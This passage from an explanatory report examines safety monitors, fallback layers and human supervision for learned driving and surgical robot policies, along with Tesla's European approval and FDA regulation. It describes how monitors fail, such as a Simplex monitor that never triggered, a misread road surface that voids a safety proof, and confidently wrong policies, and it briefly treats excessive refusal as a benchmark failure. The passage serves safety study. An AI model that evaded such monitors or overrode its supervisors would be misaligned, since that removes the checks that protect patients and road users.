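| No car ahead, snow | 18 of 18 | 6 of 18 |

The fixed version usually failed on snow by sliding out of its lane. This is good evidence that dry-road limits are unsafe on snow, but Yang, Li and colleagues did not test fixed limits set for snow, which might have prevented the same failures but made the car drive more slowly everywhere. They also argue that almost any controller could work within the limits, but they tested only a conventional controller, not a VLA policy.

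The design also puts a learned model inside the safety layer. If the model labels snow as dry road, the layer assumes four times the real grip, and the proof no longer applies. The surface label was wrong in about one test frame in 175, and the test frames came from the same simulator as the training frames. At one label every two seconds, that error rate would mean a wrong label roughly every six minutes. A safer design might let the labels tighten the limits immediately but require other evidence, such as temperature or wheel slip, before relaxing them.

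### Choosing among several paths

Alpamayo 1.5 can generate several paths for the same scene, and its reference software follows the first. In *AlpaSafe*, Wang, Guo and Shi (2026) trained a small network to choose among eight. They ran all eight paths at each of 1,575 decision points in the AlpaSim simulator (12,600 runs) and recorded which led to an at-fault collision or left the road.

The network learned to predict these outcomes from the path itself and from a list of 4,096 numbers that Alpamayo computes while processing the scene. It gives each path a collision risk, an off-road risk and an overall score. The software removes any path that is worse than another on one risk and no better on the other, then picks the highest-scoring path that remains. The choice takes 0.75 milliseconds, fast enough to run in every planning cycle.

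On scenes held out from training, 4.93% of the paths the selector chose ended in a collision or off the road, compared with 6.41% for the first path and 6.10% for a random choice. A version of the selector with no information about the scene reached about 5.65%, so roughly half of the improvement over the first path came from recognising which path shapes tend to be risky. Wang and colleagues call the results exploratory because they settled on the selection rule after analysing earlier outcomes on the same scenes. The test did not cover repeated replanning with the new selector.

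AlpaSafe improves the policy, but it is a weak independent safeguard. It must choose one of the eight paths, even if all of them hit the van. It also depends on Alpamayo's internal representation, so a pedestrian Alpamayo fails to detect may be missing from the risk estimate too.

### When a safety layer makes driving worse

In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the text given to the driving model LMDrive. LMDrive normally gets separate messages, such as an instruction to turn left and a warning about pedestrians. Their software connects these messages and adds distances, for example telling the model to turn left but yield to a pedestrian crossing five metres away. The software takes its facts directly from the CARLA simulator, a source that real cars don't have. Over 16 routes, each driven five times, the new text raised the original model's driving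 score from 32.5 to 42.7. About 60% of the gain came from the extra facts and the rest from the connecting words, though the split is uncertain.

They also added two kinds of safety layer to a fine-tuned version of LMDrive.

| Set-up | Driving score | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned LMDrive | 32.5 | 44.9% |
| With emergency braking | 22.0 | 33.7% |
| With a Simplex monitor | 33.2 | 44.5% |
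| With the new text | 40.5 | 51.9% |
| With the new text and the Simplex monitor | 35.7 | 48.6% |

The emergency brake activated whenever the time to collision fell below two seconds. It had so many false alarms that the car kept stopping and restarting until it ran out of time. The car's infraction penalties also got worse, so the extra stops did not make its driving safer.

The Simplex monitor was meant to hand control to a rule-based driver if the model's path contradicted an instruction to turn or the car got stuck, but it never did so in 96 logged runs. Li, Zhang and colleagues traced the lower score with the new text to a fixed cap on steering and throttle that was always active. With the extra information in that text, the model steered more sharply to avoid hazards, and the cap cut these manoeuvres short.

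The car completed only about half of its routes on average, so it was often failing in ways that the monitor's rules did not cover. A monitor that never triggers therefore does not show that the model is safe. These results come from one older model and simple thresholds, and a better-designed emergency brake might well help. But they are a strong reason to test the model and the safety layer together, and to repeat the tests when either changes.

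### How far to trust an action chunk

The surgical method of Su and colleagues, which replans when two versions of an action chunk diverge, is a monitor built on the model's own output. One version starts from noise $z$ and the other from $z + \epsilon\eta$, where $\eta$ is a second random sample and $\epsilon$ is small. The divergence at step $i$ is the distance between the two planned actions:

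$$\delta_i = \big\lVert A_i^{(1)} - A_i^{(2)} \big\rVert_2 .$$

The robot stops following the chunk at the first step where the divergence exceeds a fixed threshold or rises by more than a set ratio from the step before. In one trial, it carried out an average of 24 of 25 possible steps when lifting tissue, but 17 when cutting it. Shorter chunks make sense for cutting because the tissue shifts as it comes apart.

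Much of the benefit may come simply from replanning more often. In a separate comparison of ten runs per method, the robot cut out the marked tissue four times with the longest fixed chunks, six times with the best fixed length and seven times with the divergence rule. The divergence rule's one extra success over the best fixed length could easily be chance.

The plan can also be wrong when divergence is low. If the model mistakes an artery for a duct, both chunks may steer the robot toward the artery. This monitor also can't stop the robot, because the software always carries out a minimum number of steps.

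The same signal could in principle trigger a handover to the surgeon. Schmidgall and colleagues proposed handing over control when the model's confidence falls, but none of the surgical trials described so far tested this. To test it, a developer would need to provoke failures, such as a slipping grasp, and measure how many the monitor detects, how early, and how often it interrupts a safe movement. Even a good monitor helps only if the surgeon can take over in time. For cars, a change in the model's written explanation would be an unreliable trigger, because many large changes of path occur while the explanation stays the same.

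### Missed objects and unknown tissue limits

A distance rule cannot protect a pedestrian the sensors missed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend redundant sensing, so that at least two independent systems can detect any object. Suppose each system dangerously misses something once in 30,000 hours. If their errors are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if fog or glare causes even 1% of one system's failures to coincide with the other's, they fail together about once in three million hours, about 300 times as often. Radar and a camera are therefore a better pair than two similar cameras, which are more likely to fail together.

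Conservative limits help with measurement errors. If the car measures distances to within 10%, engineers can add a couple of metres to an 18-metre gap to allow for the error. But no reasonable margin makes up for failing to detect the other car.

In keyhole surgery, blood on the endoscope can block the view for both the model and any monitor that uses the same images. Force sensors still work then, so they are a valuable second source of information.

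There is also no agreed safe force for the gripper. A car's stopping distance can be calculated from its speed and tire grip, but no comparable formula gives the force at which a particular patient's gallbladder will tear. That depends on inflammation, scarring, where the gripper holds the tissue and for how long. A limit low enough for the most fragile tissue might prevent the robot from lifting healthy tissue. As a compromise, the surgeon could make the first lift, and the robot would then have to stay within the forces and area the surgeon used. This would still need testing, because tissue can weaken during an operation.

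### When stopping causes harm

RSS is designed to keep a car from causing crashes, which is a weaker guarantee than keeping it out of all crashes. For example, a false alarm might make a car brake hard on a motorway at 90 kilometres an hour, with another car 25 metres behind at the same speed. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, they would need a gap of 37.5 metres to avoid a collision, so they will hit the first car. RSS would normally assign responsibility to the driver behind, but people in both cars could be hurt.

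In surgery, a robot that freezes when bleeding starts may leave a vessel open. One that automatically opens its gripper could release a vessel it was holding closed. A safety layer therefore needs a planned safe state for each stage of the task, and these might look as follows:

| Situation | Danger of a simple rule | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Car in a motorway lane | Hard braking causes a crash from behind | Slow gradually and leave the traffic lane |
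| Car halfway past a parked van | Stopping blocks oncoming traffic | Finish passing if there is room; otherwise return behind the van |
| Gripper lifting tissue | Freezing keeps the tissue under tension | Lower the tissue until the force falls, then hold |
| Gripper holding a bleeding vessel closed | Opening restarts the bleeding | Keep holding and call the surgeon |

Koopman and colleagues take a similar approach to cars forced outside the conditions they were designed for. The car would usually stop, but engineers could plan more specific responses to failures they had identified in advance.

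Planned fallbacks make the safety layer more complex and therefore harder to verify. Braking in lane takes little information, but leaving a motorway lane requires the car to detect traffic beside and behind it. Each fallback also has to work after the failure that triggers it. If a fault disables the cameras, the car can pull over safely only if its other sensors can still find a clear path to the side of the road.

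## Can a surgeon or driver serve as the safeguard?

A surgeon or driver can prevent harm when a policy's errors develop slowly and are easy to see. People are much less reliable when they have only a second or two to react, or when the machine has worked well for so long that they no longer expect mistakes. Li Auto's driving model needs an attentive driver, and the SRT-H team ran its gallbladder robot slowly so that someone could step in. The safety of such systems depends on the supervisor as well as the policy, so a developer has to test both.

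### How much time there is

A supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to choose a response, and act before the harm occurs:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{available}}.$$

The time a surgeon or driver has to respond starts when the error becomes visible, which may be well after the model made it. It ends at the last moment when a response would still work.

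Suppose a car approaches the parked van at 50 kilometres an hour and the policy fails to react. The driver expects the car to start braking 30.5 metres away, the safe distance that the RSS formula gave, so nothing looks wrong until then. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 12 metres, which leaves the driver about 18 metres, or 1.3 seconds, to react. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to start braking hits the van at about 22 kilometres an hour. Braking earlier would avoid the crash, but a driver who always braked early would also interrupt many approaches that the policy was about to handle correctly.

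For the tissue-lifting robot, take the earlier example of tissue that tolerates 3 newtons and resists with an extra 0.2 newtons per millimetre of stretch. If the force is 1.5 newtons when the lift starts to go wrong, and the gripper keeps pulling at speed $v$ in millimetres a second, the surgeon has

$$t_{\text{available}} = \frac{3 - 1.5}{0.2\,v} = \frac{7.5}{v}\ \text{seconds}.$$

A robot moving at 20 millimetres a second covers 7.5 millimetres in less than 0.4 seconds, which is too short for almost anyone to see the problem and press a stop button. At 2 millimetres a second, it takes 3.75 seconds. A surgical developer can often gain time by slowing the robot down, whereas a car can't drive at a tenth of the speed of the traffic around it. But even during a slow pull, the surgeon has little warning if tissue close to tearing looks much like tissue under a safe load.

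These numbers are illustrative. A real budget needs measured reaction times from the people who will supervise, and the delay between the stop command and the machine stopping. If the stop command takes effect only after the current action chunk finishes, that wait could use up the whole budget.

### Experiments on people who supervise machines

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton measured how long 26 drivers in a motorway simulator took to resume control from an automated car when asked to in a non-emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. These times are longer than they would be in an emergency because the drivers had no reason to hurry, but the range is so wide that an average is a poor basis for a safety claim.

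Attentive drivers can also fail to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had people supervise a very reliable car on a test track for about half an hour. The vehicle in front then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a bag in the lane, and the automation did not respond. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed while looking at the object. They had received reminders from the car to watch the road and keep their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about its limitations. The drivers who crashed evidently saw the obstacle but expected the car to avoid it. A camera that tracks a driver's gaze can help the driver notice hazards, but it can't detect a mistaken expectation that the car will respond.

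Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that were said to come from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%, so experience reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The task involved no moving robot, so the percentages don't carry over to surgery, but a surgeon asked to confirm which duct to clip faces a similar decision.

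Published timings of surgeons taking over from an autonomous robot seem to be rare. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, 15 licensed drivers took over a simulated car through the console of a da Vinci surgical robot, which gives a limited view of the surroundings. Some alarms were false, and sometimes another car was approaching in the other lane. The researchers measured the drivers' awareness using questions asked while the simulation was paused, self-ratings and driving performance. The drivers were not supervising an operation, but the design would suit a surgical trial, especially the false alarms.

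### Watching a robot operate

Either the surgeon or the robot can decide when to hand over control. According to *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), leaving the decision to the surgeon burdens them heavily, because they must watch continuously and predict what the robot will do next. A robot that asks for help when it is uncertain reduces this burden, but the method fails when the policy is confidently wrong, and Alpamayo R1 sounded about as confident with poor images as with good ones.

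The surgeon's position also matters. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, which concerns robots under a surgeon's direct control, notes that surgeons can become so absorbed in the console that they lose track of the rest of the operating theatre. They can't see the patient or the robot's arms clearly, and collisions with the bedside assistant are common. A surgeon supervising from the bedside would see more of the room but might take longer to reach the controls.

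Surgeons who control the instruments directly also know what the instruments are about to do. In interviews for *Human–robot collaboration in surgery at the nexus of knowledge, agency, and ownership*, most participants described the robot as merging with the surgeon, who perceives it as an avatar inside the patient. When a policy moves the instruments, the surgeon no longer knows the next movement in advance and has to infer it from the image.

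Heather Agler's *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (August 2026) lists six risks that autonomy can introduce. Agler is deputy director of the FDA office responsible for surgical devices. The examples in the right-hand column apply her list to the tissue-lifting robot.

| Risk | Example during a lift |
|---|---|
| The machine carries out an error before the user can interrupt | The gripper tears the tissue within half a second |
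| Patient harm | The tear causes uncontrolled bleeding |
| Users reject the automation | The surgeon stops so many safe lifts that the robot is no help |
| Failure to adapt | The robot pulls on scarred tissue as if it were healthy |
| Automation bias | The surgeon accepts the robot's choice of structure although the anatomy looks wrong |
| Loss of situational awareness | After many uneventful lifts, the surgeon has lost track of another instrument |

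Agler suggests human factors testing, which examines how people use a device, alongside bench, animal and clinical studies. To assess supervision, such a test could deliberately introduce errors, then count the errors the surgeon misses and the safe movements the surgeon stops. It would need enough errors to estimate a low miss rate.

A better policy can also make supervision worse. Suppose a robot makes a dangerous error in one lift in 1,000 and the surgeon misses a tenth of these errors, so that one lift in 10,000 causes harm. An improved policy makes such an error in one lift in 10,000, but the surgeon pays less attention and misses half of them. Harm then occurs in one lift in 20,000, so a tenfold improvement in the policy has only halved the risk to patients.

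Patients seem to value supervision. Everyone interviewed for *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* expected the surgeon to be physically present, even if the robot performed the surgical actions. A hospital using a stroke robot without a specialist on site could not meet that expectation.

### Tesla's supervised system in Europe

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), renamed Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in autumn 2026, is the best current test of human supervision on public roads. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), describes it as an end-to-end deep-learning system. The authorities do not identify it as a VLA model in their published explanations, but its record is still evidence about drivers supervising learned software.

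The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026. Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026) reports that the approval falls under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver control assistance systems. These help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. According to Traficom, the rules already allowed hands-off assistance on motorways but required the driver to hold the wheel elsewhere. Tesla's system allows hands-off driving on other roads too, so it needed an exemption for new technology. To get one, the maker must show that the system is at least as safe as the existing rules require.

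RDW's case relies on monitoring the driver. RDW explains that sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and hands are free to take the wheel. The car warns an inattentive driver and eventually disables the system temporarily. In April, RDW said this strict monitoring made the system safer than other driver assistance systems. By June, RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* described it as "at least as safe".

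Traficom was generally positive about the system and said it often made safer decisions than a human driver. But it calls the driver's active monitoring and intervention the system's primary means of managing risk, and it identified several problems with relying on them. To intervene, the driver first has to move their hands to a wheel that may already be turning, while still watching the traffic. Tesla's manual warns of sudden, unexpected manoeuvres. Because the system can react faster than a person, the driver may have to anticipate an error instead of responding to it. Traficom also examined overtaking on two-way roads where bends and hills block the view, which is much like passing the parked van.

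Drivers could also leave themselves less time to react by speeding. The system originally let them set a speed up to 50% above the limit. Tesla argued that the car might otherwise go too slowly after misreading a sign, or disrupt traffic that was exceeding the limit. But driving 50% faster increases the braking distance by 125%. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved a lower maximum of 10% above the limit in November. At that speed, the braking distance is 21% longer than at the limit. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reports that drivers must now also hold the wheel at speeds above 130 kilometres an hour, and that the car warns them earlier when their attention lapses. Finland recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November (EconoTimes, *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System*, 2026).

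### How strong the Dutch evidence is

RDW itself tested the system for more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, made over 1,000 test runs, and used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving. It also compared test vehicles that had the system with recent Teslas that didn't, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics.

Tesla's own drivers carried out the tests in Finland. If the same was true of the European test vehicles, their drivers were probably more alert than ordinary owners, which could weaken the comparison because the driver is the main safeguard. RDW does not say in its explanation whether the analysis allowed for this.

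RDW reported in June that, after approval, nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". At the US rates that Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers, about 0.16 deaths and 11 or 12 reported injuries would be expected over the same distance. The result is encouraging if "relevant" covers every injury, but if it covers only deaths, even a much more dangerous system would usually have had none. The distance is also for equipped cars, so it may include driving with the system off.

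The later claim is weaker. TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026) reports that RDW said in November it had not needed to intervene over relevant incidents since April. That could be true even if some incidents had occurred. RDW does require monthly safety reports from Tesla instead of the usual annual ones, so it should see a problem sooner.

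The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, argued in a letter to ministers that no public evidence showed a benefit from Tesla's FSD beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires. It added that the system might create new risks, and pointed to two US federal investigations of the American version, one of them into cars running red lights. ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* also warns that drivers may rely too heavily on a system that still needs active supervision. ETSC wanted other countries to wait for an open debate and safety evidence from Dutch roads, according to Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* (2026).

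RDW replies that the American and European versions use different software and are not comparable. This is a fair objection to applying US crash figures directly to Europe. But drivers in both places have the same limitations, so American cases can still show how supervision fails.

### Two fatal crashes and the withheld records

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two American crashes from October 2025 that Electrek matched to Tesla's reports to the US regulator. In Florida, a 2020 Model 3 stopped in a live motorway lane and a lorry hit it. In Arizona, another 2020 Model 3 stopped on a motorway just after 3 a.m. and a pickup truck hit it from behind. Both Tesla drivers died. The reports confirmed that a driver assistance system had been engaged.

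The public cannot tell from these reports why the cars stopped or whether the drivers tried to respond. Tesla withheld the description of each crash, the software version, and whether the car was within its intended operating area, calling this confidential business information. The cars were also older than the models covered by the European approval. The crashes are therefore weak evidence against the European system, but they show that a supervisor may need to get a stopped car moving as well as brake.

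Popa reports that RDW also kept its safety review secret at Tesla's request. RDW says the approval process involves commercially sensitive information and is as open as the law allows. The secrecy matters because outsiders dispute the data. NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) cites a Reuters report in which independent researchers described safety figures submitted by Tesla as misleading marketing. RDW denied that Tesla's data had misled it, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). RDW's own tests reasonably answer the charge that it simply trusted Tesla, but outsiders can't check the comparison without seeing it.

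The EU could vote on the system on 15 December 2026 at the earliest. Approval needs the support of at least 15 member states representing 65% of the EU's population, and Jakobi counted 12 that had already recognised the Dutch decision. In early December, the European Commission still wanted technical changes to address safety concerns. If the vote fails, the national approvals lapse after six months. ETSC notes that if it succeeds, the Commission must propose changes to Regulation 171. Traficom expects that process to take about two years, after which other manufacturers could use the same technology. A future VLA model with a supervising driver might then qualify under rules written with Tesla's system in mind.

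### Who is liable

A patient who sues a surgeon for malpractice generally has to show that the surgeon's care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and caused the injury. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, in *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, write that using AI does not remove the surgeon's duty to meet that standard. A court could find a surgeon negligent for following an AI recommendation that a prudent surgeon would have recognised as wrong. The developer could be liable for a defective design, inadequate testing or a failure to warn, and the hospital for using a system it had not properly checked or maintained. Contracts may shift the cost among the three, and there is little legal precedent.

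Much of this reasoning assumes that the surgeon can consider the AI system's advice before acting on it, but a VLA policy moves the instrument directly. If it tears tissue in 0.4 seconds, the surgeon could argue that no competent colleague would have stopped it in time. The patient would then probably focus the case on the developer, who chose the speed, or on the surgeon's earlier decision to use the robot on that tissue.

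RDW says the driver remains responsible during supervised driving, but the manufacturer can still be held partly responsible for a crash. In August 2025, a Florida jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility for a 2019 death involving its Autopilot system, although the driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. ETSC reports that Tesla also settled a case over the death of a woman hit in 2023 by one of its cars with Full Self-Driving engaged, though a settlement does not establish who was at fault.

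At SAE level 3 and above, the human does not have to watch the road while the system is driving, so failing to watch it is not negligent in itself. Responsibility for the driving tends to move to the company behind the system. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself, and holds a company responsible instead. The person still has other duties, including responding when the car signals them to take over. Surgery has no settled equivalent, because even at surgical level 3 a surgeon watches throughout.

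Crashes shortly after a takeover request may be the hardest to judge. If a level 3 car gives its driver ten seconds to respond and hits something in the ninth, a court would have to decide whether the driver was too slow or the warning too short. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took more than 20 seconds to take over.

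## What would medical regulators require?

Medical regulators decide what a maker must prove before selling a surgical robot, but much of that proof is still undefined when a vision-language-action model chooses the robot's movements. The FDA drafted guidance on surgical robots in September 2026 but left out autonomous ones. The maker of an autonomous robot would therefore have to work out with the agency, case by case, what evidence it needs under general device law.

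### The US routes to market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines the route. Agler sets out the main routes as follows:

| Route | Typical device | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Class II (moderate risk), with a similar device already on the market | The device is substantially equivalent to the earlier one, called the predicate |
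| De Novo | Class II, but with no predicate | General rules plus "special controls" written for this type of device are enough to manage its risks |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | Class III (high risk) | The device is safe and effective, on its own evidence |

There is also a humanitarian exemption, which requires only that the probable benefit outweigh the risk. It covers conditions with fewer than 8,000 US patients a year, which rules out gallbladder removal. Device law excludes some software that advises clinicians, but this exclusion doesn't apply to software that processes medical images, as a VLA model does.

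FDA's *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015) describes surgeon-controlled robots as Class II devices, so a new one can usually seek 510(k) clearance. Autonomy can make a robot ineligible, because the law requires it to be substantially equivalent to a legally marketed device, called the predicate. The new robot must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness.

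Suppose the maker of the tissue-lifting robot names an ordinary surgeon-controlled robot as its predicate. Both grasp and lift tissue in keyhole surgery, so their intended use may well be the same. But a surgeon chooses every movement of the older robot, so nobody had to ask whether it could tell a gallbladder from a loop of bowel. If the FDA decides this is a new kind of question, the device falls into Class III by default. The maker must then either apply for premarket approval or persuade the agency, through a De Novo request, that special controls would be enough. Agler therefore warns developers that a Class II device may need premarket approval once they add autonomy.

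Special controls can cover the user as well as the machine. In questions for a session with regulators, the Society of Robotic Surgery noted that the FDA had made training programmes a special control in recent De Novo decisions on surgical robots (SRS, 2024). Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, the device can serve as a predicate, and later makers of the same type of device must meet the same controls. The first company to get a VLA function through this route would therefore help set the requirements for its competitors.

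### What the FDA has authorised so far

More autonomous surgical robots do not always face a stricter regulatory route. A review by Lee and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* identified 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023, including three with level 3 autonomy, such as the TSolution One. A regulator can check the TSolution One's cutting plan against the patient's scans and measure the cut afterwards, but a VLA model produces no comparable plan.

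The same review found that the FDA recognised only two of the 49 robots as using machine learning, although makers advertised more of them as using it. The list of cleared robots is therefore weak evidence about how the agency would treat a learned policy.

Agler's recent examples are more relevant. Moon Surgical's Maestro uses machine learning to track instruments in the endoscope image and automatically moves the camera to keep a chosen instrument centred. A function of Covidien's Touch Surgery marks where on the screen an instrument left the view. Both have reference numbers beginning with K, which the FDA gives to 510(k) submissions. The Maestro shows that a robot can move based on a learned model's output and still qualify for this easier route. But a gripper that grasps the wrong tissue may tear it, whereas a camera that follows the wrong instrument only gives the surgeon a bad view,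 which is obvious at once and usually harmless.

Generative AI has less of a regulatory record. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by September 2026, but none that used generative AI. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, reports that the company UpDoc obtained 510(k) clearance in December 2025 for a function that uses a large language model under a clinician's supervision. This appears to contradict the spokesperson, but the two accounts may differ only in what they count. According to Innolitics, the language model handles the conversation and a fixed protocol determines the treatment. A developer of surgical robots could divide the work the same way, with the model interpreting the surgeon's order and conventional software planning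 the movement, but the system would no longer be a VLA policy in the full sense.

### The draft guidance on surgical robots

The September draft covers what makers should include in a premarket submission for a robotically assisted surgical device. Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026) says it appears to be the first formal guidance on the subject from the FDA's device centre. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) lists the 50-page draft's main topics: stability and delay, control of the instruments' motion and position, visualisation, software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data, labelling and training.

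Many of these topics apply to any robot with a gripper, but the tests would need to change. The table illustrates how they might change for four of the topics, using examples that do not come from the draft.

| Topic | Surgeon-controlled robot | Robot with a VLA policy |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Time from the surgeon's hand movement to the instrument's | Also the time from a change in the tissue to a change in the plan |
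| Motion control | How closely the instrument follows the hand | No hand movement to compare with, so testers must judge whether the chosen path was acceptable |
| Visualisation | Whether the surgeon can see well enough to operate | Also whether the model still works when blood or smoke covers the lens |
| Training | How to operate the console | Also how to spot an error and take over in time |

Motion control is probably the hardest requirement to adapt. On a surgeon-controlled robot, an engineer can record the movements of the surgeon's hand and the instrument and measure the difference in millimetres. A robot told to lift the gallbladder has no single correct path to follow, so its error can't be measured this way.

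According to Medmarc, an insurer for medical device companies, the draft applies to robots that a qualified practitioner directly controls or supervises. It excludes autonomous robots, robots whose console is outside the operating room, and certain robotic catheters, although the FDA says some of the draft's advice may be relevant to autonomous and remotely operated systems. The tissue-lifting robot is hard to classify because a surgeon supervises the lift but the model carries it out. It is probably excluded, since the draft describes the devices it covers as teleoperated. The stroke robots that ARPA-H is funding could be excluded on all three grounds.

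Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with its other guidance, and address questions about animal testing and simulation, according to *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. The answer on simulation would matter a great deal to VLA developers, who cannot run thousands of trials on animals. Because the surgical simulators tested so far have shown errors, the FDA would have good reason to accept simulators for finding faults but not for proving a low injury rate.

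### The December workshop

The FDA took up the excluded robots at a public workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026. In announcing it, FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) invited manufacturers, clinicians, patients and the public to describe their experience, to help the agency evaluate benefits and risks. Medmarc lists the planned questions:

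- What terms should people use for these robots?
- What are the key technical considerations?
- What are the probable benefits and risks of autonomy and remote operation?
- What should future policy take into account, including for robots still in development?

Until the FDA defines "autonomous", a maker can't be sure whether the draft guidance covers a supervised tissue lift. Lee and colleagues' levels are one possible basis for a definition, although the tissue-lifting robot doesn't fit them neatly.

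The answers so far are general. *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* (RAPS) reports that the FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems and that progress in several fields has accelerated the development of autonomous capabilities, but neither point specifies how many animals or patients a maker needs to study. The agency may say more in the coming year, since *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI and surgical robots are among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

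Under Executive Order 14434, the FDA's website now sometimes uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence". Only the name has changed, but this may affect searches for these documents.

### Two axes of risk for generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas. Comments closed on 19 October.

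The paper is mostly about software that produces text or recommendations, but its concerns also apply to VLA models, because generative devices accept open-ended inputs and can respond differently to similar inputs. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the FDA also considers systems that plan and carry out several steps, which can count as medical devices when they control another device.

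The proposed framework places each function on two axes: what the function does, and how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) names four positions on the first axis. The surgical examples below are illustrations.

| What the function does | Example from medical software | Surgical counterpart |
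|---|---|---|
| Informs without directing | Gives a risk score for future heart disease | Outlines the blood vessels on the screen |
| Informs and directs action | Strongly urges a patient to seek emergency care | Tells the surgeon which duct to clip |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Starts a set of clinical orders while a clinician supervises | Lifts tissue while the surgeon watches |
| Acts fully autonomously | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection | Removes a clot with no specialist present |

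The second axis can outweigh the first. For example, the FDA considers it riskier for software to start clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke than to prescribe antibiotics for a confirmed infection, even if a clinician supervises both to a similar degree. By the same reasoning, lifting gauze would be rated much less risky than lifting tissue next to a large artery, though the same network might do both.

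The framework has two weaknesses for surgical robots. A clinician can read a prescription before the pharmacy fills it, but a surgeon may have less than half a second to stop a gripper that is pulling too hard. Regulators shouldn't count supervision as a safeguard unless the maker has measured whether surgeons can intervene in time. The axes also leave out how often the function fails. Two policies that do the same task would sit at the same point on the grid even if one failed a hundred times as often as the other, so regulators could use the grid to help decide how much evidence to demand, but not whether a device is safe.

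The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not linked the grid to Classes I, II and III, or specified the evidence it would expect at each position. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 but issued the key guidance only years later, and individual decisions set the practical standard in the meantime. That gives companies a reason to wait, since "no one really wants to be the guinea pig," as the lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive.

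### Examining a model like a trainee doctor

The FDA is considering an approach to testing devices before sale that is based on how doctors qualify. A device would first go through benchmarking, the equivalent of an exam, and then be tested for competence in real or realistic practice.

Innolitics lists ten elements that benchmarking could cover, and several match known weaknesses of VLA models. One is staying within the intended scope, and refusing too many proper requests also counts as a failure here. Another is robustness across repeated runs and reworded inputs. For systems that act in several steps, the FDA would look for human checkpoints before any irreversible step, such as cutting a duct. But none of the ten elements covers force, tissue damage or any other aspect of physical contact, so a surgical robot would need further tests.

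The second stage, clinical confirmation, could use five methods. They suit a surgical policy much less well than a chatbot:

| Method | What it would mean for a surgical policy |
|---|---|
| Test on past patients' data | Predict movements from recorded operations: an open-loop test |
| Shadow deployment, with outputs hidden from care | Predict movements during live surgery while the surgeon operates: also open-loop |
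| Trained actors playing patients | No direct equivalent; phantoms or animals would have to take their place |
| Clinicians' judgement of real cases | Surgeons rate the proposed movements, or video of completed ones |
| Prospective clinical study | The policy moves instruments inside patients |

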